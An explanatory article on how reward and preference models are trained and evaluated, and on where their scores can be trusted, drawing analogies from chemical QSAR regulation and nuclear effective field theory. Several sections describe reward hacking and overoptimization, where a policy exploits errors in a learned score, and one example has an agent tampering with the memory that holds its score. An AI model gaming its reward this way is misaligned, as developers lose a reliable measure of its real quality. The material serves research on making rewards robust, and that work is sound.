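# Determining the domain of validity of learned reward and preference models

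## How reward models are trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an AI system's output, usually an answer to a prompt. The score stands in for the judgment a person would make, and some authors call the network a preference model. Developers build one when they want qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a program, such as a clear summary or a tactful reply. People can recognize these qualities, but human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and training requires many of them. In the training of *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a language model from the Chinese company StepFun, each round on human-preference tasks draws eight answers to each of 512 prompts, which makes 4,096 answers to score before the next round. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a network to them, and use the network to score all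 the other answers.

A reward model's domain of validity is the set of conditions under which its error stays tolerable for a given use. The score alone does not show where that domain ends.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on comparisons in which an annotator sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. A reward model is normally a language model in which developers have replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number (Liu, Xu et al., 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*).

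A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, connects that number to the annotators' choices. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The model sets

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A reward model predicts the probability that a person would choose one answer over another by applying the logistic function to the difference between their scores. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, and the model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The gap of 1.5 gives a probability of about 0.82 that a person would choose A. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

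For each labeled pair, the training algorithm computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked A, the loss is 0.20. If the annotator picked B, it is 1.70, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to narrow the gap between the two scores or reverse it. Repeated over the whole dataset, this amounts to logistic regression on score differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models of many sizes on labels from a larger reward model that stood in for human annotators. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, none of them did much better than chance.

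The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices the same. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so the comparisons don't justify ranking a 2.0 on one prompt above a 1.0 on another. Before Gao and colleagues could compare their reward models, they had to shift each model's scores so that the starting system's answers averaged zero.

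*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions the formula makes about people: their preferences are transitive, a single number captures those preferences, only the difference in that number matters, and it makes no difference who the annotator is. The guide adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions. Under the formula, if answer A scores 1.5 higher than B, and B scores 1.5 higher than C, then A scores 3 higher than C and is preferred to it with probability 0.95, even if no one ever compared the two. Real annotators might prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A for its tact, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a complicated process of human feedback, which seems right.

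### Ranking, selection and reinforcement learning

The simplest use of the scores is to rank finished answers or filter out the bad ones. Best-of-N selection goes a step further by drawing N answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. NVIDIA used a version of this method to build conversation data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It sampled several replies to each prompt from another company's language model, used a reward model to pick the best, and trained its own model on the resulting data.

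Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the system that writes the answers, which the field calls the policy. Over many rounds the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Unchecked, this can wreck abilities that the policy had to begin with, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point, the reference policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the quantity to maximize as

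average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Researchers estimate it by sampling answers from the new policy, dividing each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. At a divergence of one nat, the unit for natural logarithms, a typical answer from the new policy is about 2.7 times as probable as it was under the reference policy.

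The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The ideal policy has an exact formula, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 1, the probability of answer A from the example relative to answer B rises by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. With β = 0.1, the factor is e^15, more than three million. A weak penalty thus makes the policy almost always choose the higher-scoring answer, even when the gap in scores is modest and comes from an error.

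Best-of-N leaves the policy's weights alone, but the procedure as a whole behaves like a new policy and has a divergence of its own. The standard formula is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

When the reference policy's possible answers are ranked by score, the position u of a single draw is uniformly distributed from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1) at position u. Because the density for a single draw is 1, this is also the ratio by which best-of-N changes the answer's probability. Averaged over best-of-N answers, the logarithm of this ratio is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, so the total is log N − (N − 1)/N.

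The formula gives about 1.8 nats for N = 16 and about 7.3 for N = 4,096. Gao and colleagues went as far as N = 60,000, which is roughly 10 nats. Each doubling of N adds at most 0.7 nats, so the N required grows quickly as the target divergence increases.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-N can at most choose the better output every time, which gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with N. The bound is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that N draws rarely repeat one, which is a safe assumption for paragraphs of text but not for yes-or-no questions.

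A value model is easy to confuse with a reward model. It predicts how much reward will follow from a situation or an action, for example the chance that a half-written proof will end in a correct result. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses such a prediction in place of the reward when an answer hits the length limit before it is finished. The prediction depends on who or what completes the work, and Liu and colleagues point out that a logically correct step does not necessarily make success more likely.

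The other relative comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward network. Its implicit reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. This expression comes from solving the exact solution above for the score and dropping a constant that depends only on the prompt.

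### Accuracy and calibration

Before training, developers set aside some of the labeled pairs. Gao and colleagues, for instance, held out 10,000 of their 100,000 pairs. Accuracy is the share of these held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher, and random guessing would get about 50%.

Accuracy does not depend on confidence, since a predicted probability of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99. Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) explains it with weather forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains 30% of the time. Similarly, when a calibrated reward model's scores imply an 80% chance that people will choose a particular answer from a pair, people choose that answer in 80% of such pairs.

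The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, computes it by first grouping predictions by probability. For each group, it takes the difference between the average predicted probability and the share of cases in which people agreed with the model. It then averages these differences, weighting each group by its size. For example, a model might give its favored answer a probability of 0.9 in 600 of 1,000 held-out pairs, and people agree in 480 of them (80%). In the other 400 it gives a probability of 0.6, and people agree in 240 (60%). The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, and the accuracy is 72%.

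A reward model can have a low calibration error and still be unreliable. *RewardUQ* counts each pair in both orders, so a model that assigns 50% to every comparison would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Pooling different kinds of data can also hide errors. Thies and colleagues imagine a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain under two different weather patterns, when the true rates are 20% and 40%. The errors cancel, and the forecaster looks calibrated. Similarly, a reward model could be overconfident about medical questions and underconfident about poetry but look calibrated overall.

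Thies and colleagues found that reward models' calibration correlated strongly, though not perfectly, with their accuracy on a popular benchmark. Neither measure guarantees that a reward model will work well in use. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy on isolated pairs may not predict how well the model performs in best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and that performance can drop when the questions or the style of the answers change.

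### Where learned scores remain in use

Developers avoid learned rewards where they can. If a math problem has a known answer or code comes with tests, a short program can check the policy's output, and the policy has less room to exploit that program than a learned reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible and reserving learned rewards for things like open-ended helpfulness.

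*GLM-5* (2026), a Chinese language model, is trained with a mixture of three kinds of reward for work such as writing, role-play and translation. Fixed rules are precise but cover little. Networks that output only a score give a steady signal, but the model being trained can exploit superficial patterns in what they reward. Generative reward models, which are language models that evaluate an answer in text or structured form, are harder to exploit in this way, but their signal is noisier.

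*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) entirely replaces the reward model that outputs only a score. On tasks that are hard to verify, it uses a language model to grade answers against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. This requires only a small set of human annotations. The rubric grader is still a learned judge, however, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric rewards depend strongly on the grader's quality.

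### Cases nobody judged

A reward model's training data directly covers only the training pairs, which don't need scoring because annotators have already judged them. Every other use involves scoring answers without a human judgment to rely on. Held-out pairs differ least from the training pairs because they come from the same pool.

*Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) sorts the ways a score can go wrong into model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralization. The circle of three answers above is an example of misspecification, because no single score could fit it. Preferences are ambiguous when the judgments leave open what people want. Reward misgeneralization occurs when the network fits the judgments it was trained on but scores new answers wrongly.

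Optimization makes these problems worse because it selects answers that the reward model scores highly, rather than sampling at random. In best-of-N with N = 4,096, the winner typically ranks in about the top 1/4,096 of what the reference policy would write, as scored by the reward model. A set of 90,000 comparisons holds 180,000 answers, and if those came from the same policy, only about 44 would rank that high for their prompts. Reinforcement learning can go further, to answers that the reference policy would almost never produce.

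An answer can reach the top of such a ranking because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Selecting for high scores favors both kinds of answer, and stronger selection makes it more likely that an overrated answer will beat the good ones. Gao and colleagues found that with enough selection, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls, which they call overoptimization.

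## What "domain of validity" means for a reward model

Relativity replaced Newton's theory as the best account of gravity, but Newton's equations still work well where gravity is weak and speeds are far below that of light, as in the solar system. The philosophers Baron, Le Bihan and Read use the term "effective law" in *Scientific Theory and Possibility* for a regularity of this kind, which holds in one specified domain and breaks down in another. They define a theory's domain of validity as the set of circumstances in which the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it fits what people observe.

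"This score tracks what people prefer" is also a regularity that holds in some cases and fails in others. A physicist who says that Newton's theory fits the solar system can leave a lot unsaid, because physicists agree on what a planet's position is and roughly how close a prediction should come. Reward models come with no such agreement, so a statement of their domain needs four entries:

- the target: whose judgments the score should match, and what instructions those people follow;
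- the use: what someone will do with the scores, such as filtering answers, best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning;
- the tolerated error: how far the result may fall short, in a measure that suits the use;
- the conditions: the prompts, the answers and the policies for which the error stays within that tolerance.

A developer might want to summarize news articles. The target might be the choices of trained annotators who have read the article, and the use might be best-of-16 selection. The developer might require the selected summaries to achieve at least half the improvement that the annotators would get by choosing from the same sixteen summaries. The conditions might be English articles of up to 1,000 words and summaries sampled from one specific version of the policy. If any of these entries changes, the developer needs new evidence for the claim.

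Even a strong reward model's accuracy depends on the conditions. On *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the top-ranked model picked the one good answer out of four 98% of the time when the bad answers strayed from the request, but 66% of the time when the prompt contained a precise constraint, such as avoiding the letter u.

Baron and colleagues consider the worry that people learn a theory's domain only in retrospect, as physicists arguably learned the exact limits of Newton's theory from relativity. They reply that one can infer the domain from the situations in which the theory has worked. They would trust a theory in those situations if it has succeeded widely, many attempts to find violations have failed, and no well-supported principle predicts a violation. This standard is reasonable for gravity but helps less with a reward model, which is meant to score answers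 that nobody has checked. Gao and colleagues' overoptimization results give reason to expect violations under strong selection. Physicists can also often estimate in advance where a theory will fail, from the size of the effects it leaves out.

### Score levels across prompts

Some uses fall outside the domain for a reason that requires no experiment. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x, and let c be any function of the prompt alone. Define a second reward model by r′(x, A) = r(x, A) + c(x). For two answers to the same prompt,

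r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Only this difference enters the Bradley-Terry formula, so r and r′ give the same probabilities and the same training loss on any number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Whether c is zero everywhere or 50 on every prompt about tax law, annotators' choices would provide no evidence about it.

The offset c(x) doesn't affect best-of-N selection, because it adds the same amount to all N answers. It also doesn't affect the ideal policy under a KL penalty, because it multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by e^(c(x)/β), and normalization removes that factor. But keeping only answers that score above 1.0, or comparing average scores across topics to find the policy's weakest ones, does depend on c(x). A trained network has some offset for each prompt, and it may be sensible, but comparisons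 within prompts give no evidence that it is.

The same limit applies to whole subjects. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning how strongly people prefer one answer to another, notes that comparisons can determine the relative scores of two items only if a chain of comparisons links them. If annotators only compare poems with poems and code with code, the data give no basis for ranking a poem against a program.

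The same reward score can mean different things on different prompts, as an early check in *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed. The researchers trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, using PaLM-2 S, a Google model now several generations old. For each of ten test prompts, they scored 100 answers from the reference policy and plotted the scores against the answers' ranks. They called a model calibrated if the points lay on the diagonal, which is different from calibration in the sense of confidence matching accuracy. On most prompts the points were far from the diagonal, and the size of the deviation varied by prompt. Ten prompts is a small sample, and Bradley-Terry training doesn't require scores to equal ranks. The variation between prompts is more informative, since it means that one score can correspond to quite different ranks.

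They replaced each score with the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower, which removes any offset c(x). The estimate is rough. By their error bound, 100 samples put all the shares for a prompt within about 0.14 of their true values with 95% probability. The share is also still relative to the policy, so if the policy can't do a task at all, its least bad attempt still gets a share near 1.

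### Agreement that selection cannot use

A judge can track the target across prompts and still be poor at choosing among answers to one prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and each answer had a stored reference score that served as the target. The judge, GPT-5, rated each answer from 0 to 100. It was a prompted language model, not a trained reward model, but both are used to select answers in the same way.

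Across all the answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. Landesberg then used the judge to pick the best answer from each set of four. Its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have achieved. It picked the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Some prompts get poor answers from every policy, and the judge's scores reflected that, which raised the overall correlation. This agreement doesn't help best-of-4 selection, because all four answers share a prompt. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average score, the correlation fell to 0.27. So this judge did comparatively well at scoring differences between prompts,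 which Bradley-Terry comparisons don't determine, but badly at scoring differences between answers to the same prompt, which selection depends on.

The rating scale was part of the problem, because the judge used only about 20 distinct values and two thirds of the pairs were ties. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, having the judge compare the two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. But better questions didn't close the gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations. All five judges that Landesberg tested on 500 prompts showed this gap, including the strongest, GPT-5.2, which scored 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts. The choice of test answers can also make a judge look better than it is. Adding deliberately bad answers raised GPT-5's overall correlation to 0.82, although it was no better at telling close answers apart.

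The reference scores are only stand-ins for quality, and Landesberg did not train any policy against the judge. Within those limits, the result clearly shows that whether a judge is valid can depend on its use, even when the judge, target and answers stay the same. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be the right measure for comparing whole systems over many prompts.

In a newer example from robotics, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports tests of models that score recordings of robots at work. On 28 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random pick. But of 33 attempts that achieved nothing, 15% scored at least as high as the median successful attempt at the same task. A developer might therefore use this model to choose the best of several attempts, but not to certify that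 a task is done.

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure everything a reward model needs for reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of quite different quality, and that accuracy predicted results better for best-of-N than for a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Malik and colleagues likewise found that their benchmark predicted best-of-N results well, but that in reinforcement learning a high-scoring reward model could give much worse results if it came from a different model lineage than the policy.

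*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers one explanation. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy currently writes, the policy improves slowly, even if those scores rank the answers correctly. Such a reward model is inside its domain if the tolerated error is defined by ranking accuracy, but outside it if the error is defined by how much the policy improves after a fixed amount of training. The second measure seems better when the reward model is used for training.

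### Training data, confidence and the current policy

A reward model's domain of validity overlaps with its training distribution, but the two are not the same. In *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), a test with number puzzles, best-of-n with a reward model did nearly as well as best-of-n with the true reward on the kinds of puzzle seen in training. It did much worse on unseen kinds, especially with more samples.

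A reward model can fail on its own training data, as it must when the annotators' preferences form a cycle, and it can remain useful away from that data. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) trained a robot policy with a learned reward and checked the reward model against a simulator's record of which attempts succeeded. As training changed the policy's attempts, the reward model became somewhat more likely to label the remaining failures as successes. It still recognized most successes, and most of the attempts it labeled successful had succeeded, so the policy kept improving.

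High confidence is another poor substitute. Malik and colleagues' benchmark includes requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow," to which "red" and "green" are equally good answers. A reward model that works well gives them nearly equal scores, and hence a predicted probability near 0.5, so it is right even though its confidence is close to the minimum. Conversely, reward models that share an error can agree with one another and all be wrong. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the scores alone can't expose such an error.

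The policy's current answers form a third region, which shifts during training. A policy near its starting point may produce answers from only a small part of the domain, so good test results on those answers are weak evidence of how the reward model will perform on later ones. After overoptimization, most of the policy's answers may fall outside the domain. *RHyVE* (2026), a method for choosing among reward functions written by a language model, treats each candidate as a hypothesis whose usefulness can depend on how competent the learner has become. This fits well with the four-part definition, in which the domain is a fixed set of conditions that a policy can enter or leave as it learns.

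### Average error and selected error

A tolerance can apply to the average answer or to every answer. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply it to the average. They count a reward as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy visits. In one of their examples, a traffic simulation, average speed is a proxy for short commutes, and the two are correlated while the cars drive roughly as people do. Under this definition, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches.

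Optimization leads a policy into situations where the proxy no longer tracks the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on proxies that initially correlated with the true reward in four realistic settings: traffic, pandemic response, blood glucose control and language-model training. In each, the correlation broke down and the trained policy achieved less true reward than the base policy.

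A reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about some answers. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers perfectly. The remaining one is worthless, with a quality of −5, but gets a score of +5. The average error is still only 0.01, and the correlation between score and quality is 0.95.

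With N = 16, best-of-N picks a worthless answer 1.6% of the time, and the average quality of the winners is about 1.7, a large gain. With N = 500, it picks a worthless answer 39% of the time, and the average winner is slightly worse than a single random answer. With N = 4,096, it picks a worthless answer 98% of the time, even though the reward model and its average error are the same in all three cases.

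A low average error gives some protection when selection is mild. Best-of-N can only pick an answer it has drawn, so it raises the probability of any answer at most N-fold, as a formula in Balashankar and colleagues' paper also shows. The average error among the winners is therefore at most N times the average error among single draws. In the example, this bound is 0.16 for N = 16, which is close to the true figure. For N = 4,096 the bound is 41, which is useless because no error in the example exceeds 10.

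How fast errors grow under selection depends mostly on the rare large ones. Afrin and Shihab proved that if errors have thin tails, like those of a bell curve, the score of the highest-scoring of K answers overstates its quality on average by at most √(2v log K), plus any offset for the prompt, where v is the variance if the errors follow a bell curve. The errors in the example have a variance of about 0.1. If they followed a bell curve, they would inflate the top score among 4,096 answers by at most 1.3 points on average, but the worthless answers inflate it by almost 10. A test on a few hundred random answers could easily miss the worthless ones.

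Requiring that the reward model never mislead anyone would avoid this problem, but the requirement is too strict to be useful. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They showed that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this requires one of the two rewards to be constant. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the remaining exception, a proxy that is the true reward up to scaling. Neither case is much help to someone who needs a proxy for the true reward.

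*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) falls between these extremes. It trains policies against every plausible reward that correlates strongly enough with the true one, instead of against a single proxy. A workable rule for stating a domain is to average the reward model's error over the answers that the application selects, and to require that this average stay tolerable for every policy the conditions allow. For best-of-16 sampling from a fixed policy, this means checking the error on the answer chosen from each set of 16. For reinforcement learning, the average must stay tolerable for every policy that training might pass through.

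### A game the agent cannot leave

A domain of validity can include unlimited optimization, as the Atari game Breakout shows. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and an agent trained to maximize the score becomes very good at the game. The score is a fixed rule rather than a learned model, but the same four entries describe its domain. The target is skillful play, the use is reinforcement learning, the tolerance allows small differences in style, and the conditions allow any policy that acts only through the game's controls.

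The Breakout score is an imperfect measure of the target. Bricks farther from the paddle earn more points, so a high-scoring agent favors them even when a person would rather clear the screen quickly. This error stays small under any amount of training because the agent can only play Breakout. It can't raise its score by changing the rest of the world, which nobody would want. Unless the code has a bug, every policy the agent can reach is inside the domain of validity.

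The result depends on all four entries. If the target were the fastest possible finish, the preference for distant bricks might exceed the tolerance. If a bug let the agent write to the memory that holds the score, the conditions would no longer cover everything it could do. A language model that writes a few hundred words has many more possible outputs, and some of them are likely to be bad answers with high scores. The rough reward is safe in Breakout because the agent has a narrow range of actions, so its success there is poor evidence that an equally rough reward would work elsewhere.

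### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemical regulators have required a stated domain for predictive models for more than two decades. These models, called quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSARs), predict a property such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed that five items should accompany such a model: a defined endpoint, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of fit and predictive power, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* sets out these items.

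The endpoint corresponds to the target of a reward model. The OECD asks for a precise definition of it because laboratories can measure the same property with different protocols and under different conditions, and a model has to predict the results of one particular procedure. Similarly, two groups of annotators who rate "helpfulness" from different instructions may be measuring different things.

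OECD's later *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) describes the applicability domain as the range of chemical structures and responses in which a model predicts with a given reliability. This definition covers the tolerated error and most of the conditions. The framework treats the use as the regulatory purpose, and says regulators should reassess a model when they want it for a new purpose. They should also assess individual predictions, because experience has shown that a valid model can produce unacceptable ones. *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity*, from COM, a British advisory committee on chemicals that damage genes, likewise recommends relying on a prediction only if the substance falls within the model's domain.

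Several of the OECD's practical points carry over to reward models. A narrower domain generally allows better performance, so an accuracy figure means little without the domain it was measured in. Predictions for substances near the boundary need closer individual review, and regulators should normally disregard predictions for substances clearly outside it. The OECD also warns that a model that looks for harmful molecular fragments may fail to flag one simply because its training never covered that fragment. A reward model may likewise fail to penalize a new kind of bad answer because its training never covered that kind.

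Chemists haven't agreed on how to define a model's domain. *Applicability domain* argues that competing definitions confuse users and make the domains of different models almost impossible to compare. It proposes assessing confidence separately for the model, the prediction and the decision based on that prediction.

The comparison with chemistry weakens once a policy starts to learn from the scores. Training on the scores changes the policy's answers, whereas a molecule submitted to a regulator has the same structure whatever the model predicts. The conditions for a reward model therefore also have to include a limit on how far the policy's answers may change.

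## How physicists find where an effective theory fails

Physicists often work with theories that they know will fail at high enough energy, and they can estimate that energy in advance. An effective field theory describes low-energy processes in detail and uses a few fitted numbers to represent the effects of everything heavier. The theory's breakdown scale is the energy or momentum at which those numbers are no longer enough.

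Nuclear physics has the most carefully tested examples. The force between a proton and a neutron ultimately comes from quarks, but calculating it from quarks is very hard. Chiral effective field theory instead treats protons and neutrons as particles that exchange pions, the lightest carriers of the nuclear force. Pionless effective field theory leaves out the pions too, so physicists expect it to fail at a lower energy.

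### A series of shrinking corrections

An effective theory's prediction is a sum of corrections, each of which should be smaller than the one before. Furnstahl, Klco and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying truncation errors in effective field theory*, write the prediction for a measurable quantity X as

X = X₀ × (c₀ + c₁Q + c₂Q² + c₃Q³ + …)

X₀ sets the overall size. It is usually the simplest prediction the theory makes, in which case c₀ is 1. The other coefficients are plain numbers. Q is the expansion parameter, the ratio of the momentum p in the process to the breakdown scale Λ_b:

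Q = p / Λ_b

Nuclear physicists give both the momentum and the breakdown scale in MeV (millions of electronvolts). If the momentum is 200 MeV and the breakdown scale is 600 MeV, their ratio Q is one third, so each additional power of Q shrinks a term by a factor of three.

The terms shrink in this way only if the coefficients don't grow to make up for it. Physicists assume that the coefficients are all of order one, which they call naturalness, because they see no reason for a very large or very small number to be left over once X₀ and Q account for the relevant scales. In nuclear physics, there is no general proof that constants of order one in the theory's equations lead to coefficients of order one in its predictions. *Quantifying Correlated Truncation Errors in Effective Field Theory* (Melendez, Furnstahl and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends checking the assumption in every application.

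### The error from stopping early

Nobody can calculate infinitely many terms, so physicists stop at some order k. The terms they leave out make up the truncation error:

X₀ × (c_{k+1}Q^{k+1} + c_{k+2}Q^{k+2} + …)

The missing coefficients are unknown, but naturalness suggests their typical size. Suppose each is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation c̄. The variances of the missing terms then add up to a geometric series, and its square root gives the expected error as a fraction of X₀:

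expected relative error = c̄ × Q^{k+1} / √(1 − Q²)

With a breakdown scale of 600 MeV, terms up to third order and c̄ = 1, Q⁴ is 1/81 at 200 MeV and the expected error is 1.3%. At 400 MeV, Q is two thirds and the expected error is about 27%. At 500 MeV it is 87%, and at 600 MeV the formula gives infinity. Calculating the fourth-order term as well would multiply each error by Q, reducing it to 0.4% at 200 MeV but only to 18% at 400 MeV.

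A theory therefore becomes inaccurate well before its breakdown scale. In this example, someone who can tolerate an error of 10% could use the theory up to about 320 MeV, but someone who needs 1% would have to stop below 200 MeV. The usable range depends on the number of terms and the tolerated error as well as on the breakdown scale, which is a property of the theory itself.

In practice c̄ is also unknown, so physicists estimate it from the coefficients they have already calculated. Furnstahl and colleagues analyze a simple case in which each coefficient is equally likely to take any value within some unknown bound. If n coefficients are known, the next one has a probability of n/(n + 1) of being no larger than the largest so far, because each of the n + 1 coefficients is equally likely to be the largest. With three known coefficients, an error bar equal to the largest coefficient times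 the first omitted power of Q has a 75% chance of covering the next term.

### Plotting errors against energy

Physicists can find the breakdown scale Λ_b by comparing a theory's predictions with measurements and plotting the errors against momentum p, in a graph called a Lepage plot after the physicist Peter Lepage. If the theory includes terms up to order k, its error should grow roughly as (p/Λ_b)^{k+1}. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line of slope k + 1, so a theory with more terms has a steeper line and a smaller error at low momentum. The lines for different orders should meet near the breakdown scale, where adding terms no longer reduces the error.

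The chiral theory's corrections depend on the pion's mass, about 138 MeV, as well as on the momentum of the colliding particles. Physicists usually put the larger of the two in the numerator of Q. When the momentum drops below about 138 MeV, the error therefore stops falling and the lines flatten out.

Epelbaum, Krebs and Meißner used error plots to estimate a breakdown scale of 400 to 600 MeV for their version of the chiral theory, depending on a technical setting discussed below. Furnstahl and colleagues point out that this estimate was not statistically rigorous. An error plot also requires the correct value at each momentum, so it can't be made where there are no measurements.

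### Inferring the scale from successive corrections

The corrections also give information about the breakdown scale. For example, suppose a neutron with an energy of 96 MeV hits a proton at rest, which corresponds to a momentum of 212 MeV. The total cross section measures how likely the two are to scatter, in units of area called millibarns (mb). Furnstahl and colleagues list the chiral predictions for it at successive orders as 84.8, 75.1, 78.3, 77.5 and 78.0 mb. There is no first-order correction because a symmetry makes c₁ zero.

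Each correction is the difference between two neighboring predictions. Dividing it by 84.8 mb and by the right power of Q gives its coefficient. Q depends on the breakdown scale, so each guess at the scale gives a different set of coefficients.

| Order | Correction (mb) | Coefficient if Λ_b = 300 MeV | Coefficient if Λ_b = 600 MeV | Coefficient if Λ_b = 1,200 MeV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −9.7 | −0.23 | −0.92 | −3.7 |
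| 3 | +3.2 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 6.8 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −0.04 | −0.61 | −9.7 |
| 5 | +0.5 | 0.03 | 1.07 | 34 |

With a guess of 300 MeV, the coefficients shrink from order to order because the theory converges faster than the guess implies, so the guess is too low. With a guess of 1,200 MeV, they grow, so the guess is too high. With a guess of 600 MeV, they are all close to one.

Melendez, Wesolowski and Furnstahl (2018), in *Bayesian truncation errors in chiral effective field theory*, turn this comparison into a probability distribution. They begin with a prior, a distribution that describes what they assume before looking at the corrections. Theirs gives equal weight to equal ratios, so the breakdown scale is as likely to lie between 300 and 600 MeV as between 600 and 1,200. They then use Bayes' theorem to update the prior with the corrections. With four coefficients, the probability density for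 Λ_b is proportional to

Λ_b¹³ / (c₂² + c₃² + c₄² + c₅²)²

where the coefficients are the ones that each value of Λ_b implies. The expression is largest where the coefficients are roughly equal in size. For the corrections in the table it peaks near 540 MeV. At 600 MeV the density is 93% of its peak value, at 300 MeV it is 24%, and at 1,200 MeV it is 4%. One energy therefore gives a fairly rough estimate.

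Multiplying the results from several energies and scattering angles narrows the distribution, but this is justified only if the results are independent. Corrections change smoothly with energy, so two nearby energies provide almost the same evidence. Melendez and colleagues estimated by eye that points need to be about 80 MeV apart in energy, or 40 degrees apart in angle, to be independent. Their data extended to 350 MeV, so they could use only four or five independent energies. Using many more would make the result look more precise than it is.

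### Testing the error bars

A consistency plot, also called a calibration curve, tests whether the stated error bars are the right size. It works much like a check of the calibration of a reward model's confidence. Physicists choose a set of predictions for which the next order is already known. For each percentage from 0 to 100, they calculate error bars at that level and plot the share of next-order predictions that fall inside them. If the error bars are the right size, 68% of the next-order predictions fall inside the 68% bars, and the plot follows a diagonal line.

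If too many predictions fall inside the error bars, the bars are too wide, which suggests that Q is too large and the assumed breakdown scale too low. If too few fall inside, the assumed scale is probably too high. A poor assumption about how the coefficients are distributed can also cause either result, so physicists repeat the test with several assumed distributions.

Furnstahl and colleagues ran this test on 16 chiral predictions, at four orders and four energies. A breakdown scale of about 780 MeV fit best when they assumed that the coefficients were spread evenly within a bound, and about 660 MeV fit better than 600 when they assumed a bell curve. Neither result rules out 600 MeV. With 16 independent predictions, about 11 should fall inside their 68% error bars, but 9 or 13 would be unsurprising. Almost all the scales they tried gave counts within the range expected 95% of the time.

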